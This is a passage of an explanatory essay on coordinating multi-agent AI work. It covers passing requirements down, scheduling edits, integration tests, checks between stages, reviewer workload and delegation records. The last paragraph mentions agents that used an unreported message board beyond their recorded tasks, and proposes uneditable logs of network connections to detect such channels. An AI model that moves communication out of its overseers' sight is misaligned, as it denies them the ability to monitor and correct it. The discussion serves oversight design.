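An orchestrator could prevent some failures by giving each agent the requirements of the whole task. The translating agent would then know that the leaflet was for children. In the AMBIPOM tests, a model repaired part of a plan more accurately when it could read the whole plan, which is some evidence that wider context helps.

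Copying a requirement isn't always enough. If the three agents building the web page each know that the page must load within two seconds, each might make a part that takes 1.5 seconds. If the parts load one after another, the page takes 4.5 seconds. As with the workshop's budget, someone has to divide the limit among the agents.

Other requirements can't be divided this way. Suppose a hospital wants a report that nobody can use to identify a patient. One agent makes a table of patients by age and postcode, and another makes a table of rare operations by postcode and date. Neither table identifies anyone by itself, but a reader might identify a patient by combining them. Both agents could know the requirement and honestly report that they had met it.

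Passing everything down also has drawbacks. If an orchestrator gives 100 agents the same 2,000-word brief, they have to read 200,000 words between them. More context can also influence an agent in ways it shouldn't, as users' wrong suggestions did in Radhakrishnan and colleagues' tests. An orchestrator could try to keep agents informed without biasing them by passing on requirements and leaving out opinions about the answer.

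An orchestrator can also prevent agents from interfering with each other's files by changing how it divides the work. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a scheduling problem. A planner gives agents separate parts of the code and chooses the order in which to merge their work. The paper's benchmark, NP-Bench, compares this with detecting conflicts as they arise and with no coordination. Separate areas would have prevented one agent from deleting another's functions. But agents that never edit the same file may still conflict, for example if one renames a field and another's code still uses the old name. The planner may also have to make agents wait for each other, which loses some of the speed gained by dividing the work.

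### Testing the combined result

Testing the combined result can catch an incompatibility even if no one predicted its cause. In CooperBench, the merging software found no conflict between the new functions and the rewritten class, but the merged program failed as soon as it tried to load one of the missing functions. A supervisor should therefore not treat a clean merge as a check of the whole task.

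Like the conditions in OrchVis, tests cover only what someone thought to include. If no test checks whether "CA" and "ca" are grouped together, the wrong default may go unnoticed. Writing good tests also takes expertise. Eight of CooperBench's researchers, all with professional software experience, created its features, tests and solutions. A report or a business plan may have no equivalent of a program that runs and gives a clear result.

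A failed test may not reveal which parts are incompatible. If 12 agents each add a feature, there are 66 pairs to test. If any group of features could cause the problem, there are

2¹² − 12 − 1 = 4,083

combinations of two or more. The supervisor needs only one test of all 12 together to find out whether the result works. Testing smaller groups is worthwhile mainly when that test fails and someone has to find the cause.

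Checks between stages can catch an error before other agents build on it. *Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for drug discovery, where choosing a protein form unrelated to the disease would make all the later searches for compounds useless. Those searches could waste hours of computing time even if they ran perfectly. The system checks that each stage's output meets set requirements before the next stage uses it, and sends highly uncertain decisions to scientists for review. It also restricts each agent's tools, so that an agent doing a literature search can't start a computationally demanding simulation.

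A format check would pass a correctly formatted record for the wrong protein. A scientist might notice the mistake, but only if the system asked for a review at that point and the scientist knew enough about the disease. Cao and colleagues write that Mozi's safeguards "completely mitigate error accumulation". That claim is too strong for a system that depends on these checks.

### A reviewer who sees the whole

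A reviewer who saw the original request and all the results could notice problems that no individual agent can see, such as the two hospital tables that together identify a patient. In CooperBench, single agents saw both features and got better results, which is consistent with this. But they also wrote the code, so the experiment doesn't show that a reviewer who came in afterwards would find the same problems.

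People can miss errors even when they have access to everything, as participants did in the Magentic-UI studies. Reviewing many agents is harder still, and Tomašev and colleagues compare the problem to a manager's "span of control", the number of workers one person can effectively manage. They note that long reasoning traces and frequent task switching make it harder for experts to detect errors.

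A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each of 50 agents' results needs more than eight hours, and checking the results against each other would add 1,225 pairs. To choose which pairs to compare, the reviewer needs to know which agents rely on the same files, data or assumptions. A goal tree alone doesn't contain this information, but an orchestrator could add it as links between branches.

A language model could do the review more cheaply, but it might make the same mistakes as the agents, especially if it is the same model, or accept their claims as readily as the later agents did in the forecasting example. To measure the value of the review, researchers could use merged work in which every part passes its own tests but some combinations fail. They could show some reviewers the whole and others one part at a time, then compare how many failures each group misses and how many false alarms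 it raises.

### Recording who delegated what

Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping detailed records of delegation. Before an agent starts work, an agreement would state its role, its limits, how often it must report and how someone will verify the result. An agent that delegates part of its task would pass on only the permissions needed for that part. For example, if the agent translating the leaflet asked another agent to check medical terms, it could give that agent access to the leaflet but not to the user's email.

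When agent A delegates a task to agent B and B delegates part of it to agent C, A may be unable to monitor C directly. In the proposal, B checks C's work and sends A a signed report, which might include a quality score and the computing time used. A then has to judge whether B is good at checking. The signature proves that the report came from B and that nobody altered it, but not that C did good work or that B checked it properly.

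If a record includes the full text of each request between agents, a supervisor can find the handover at which a requirement such as "for children" disappeared and correct the instructions there. A goal tree could link each subgoal to this text. The record wouldn't prevent the loss by itself, and it would help during the work only if someone compared the requests before the agents acted on them.

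Tomašev and colleagues also recommend "contract-first decomposition", dividing a task until someone can verify the result of each part. This makes local checks more reliable, but it could also create more opportunities for cross-subtask failures, because every further division needs its own check that the parts together achieve the goal above them. Easily verified contracts for the two hospital tables would not help if neither covered what readers could learn from the tables together.

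The proposal is a design, and experiments still need to test its benefits. It also creates extra work, including negotiating the agreements, checking the work and storing the records. For short, low-risk tasks with predictable results, Tomašev and colleagues suggest skipping the procedure and doing the work directly. For example, an agent that can look up a postcode in ten seconds has little reason to spend a minute arranging for another agent to do it.

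Delegation records also cover only the delegation that agents report. A supervisor could have read a complete record of the tasks OpenAI had assigned and still not known about the message board. To find such a channel, a supervisor needs a separate log of the agents' network connections and file changes, preferably one that the agents can't edit. The supervisor can then look for connections between agents whose branches were supposed to be separate.
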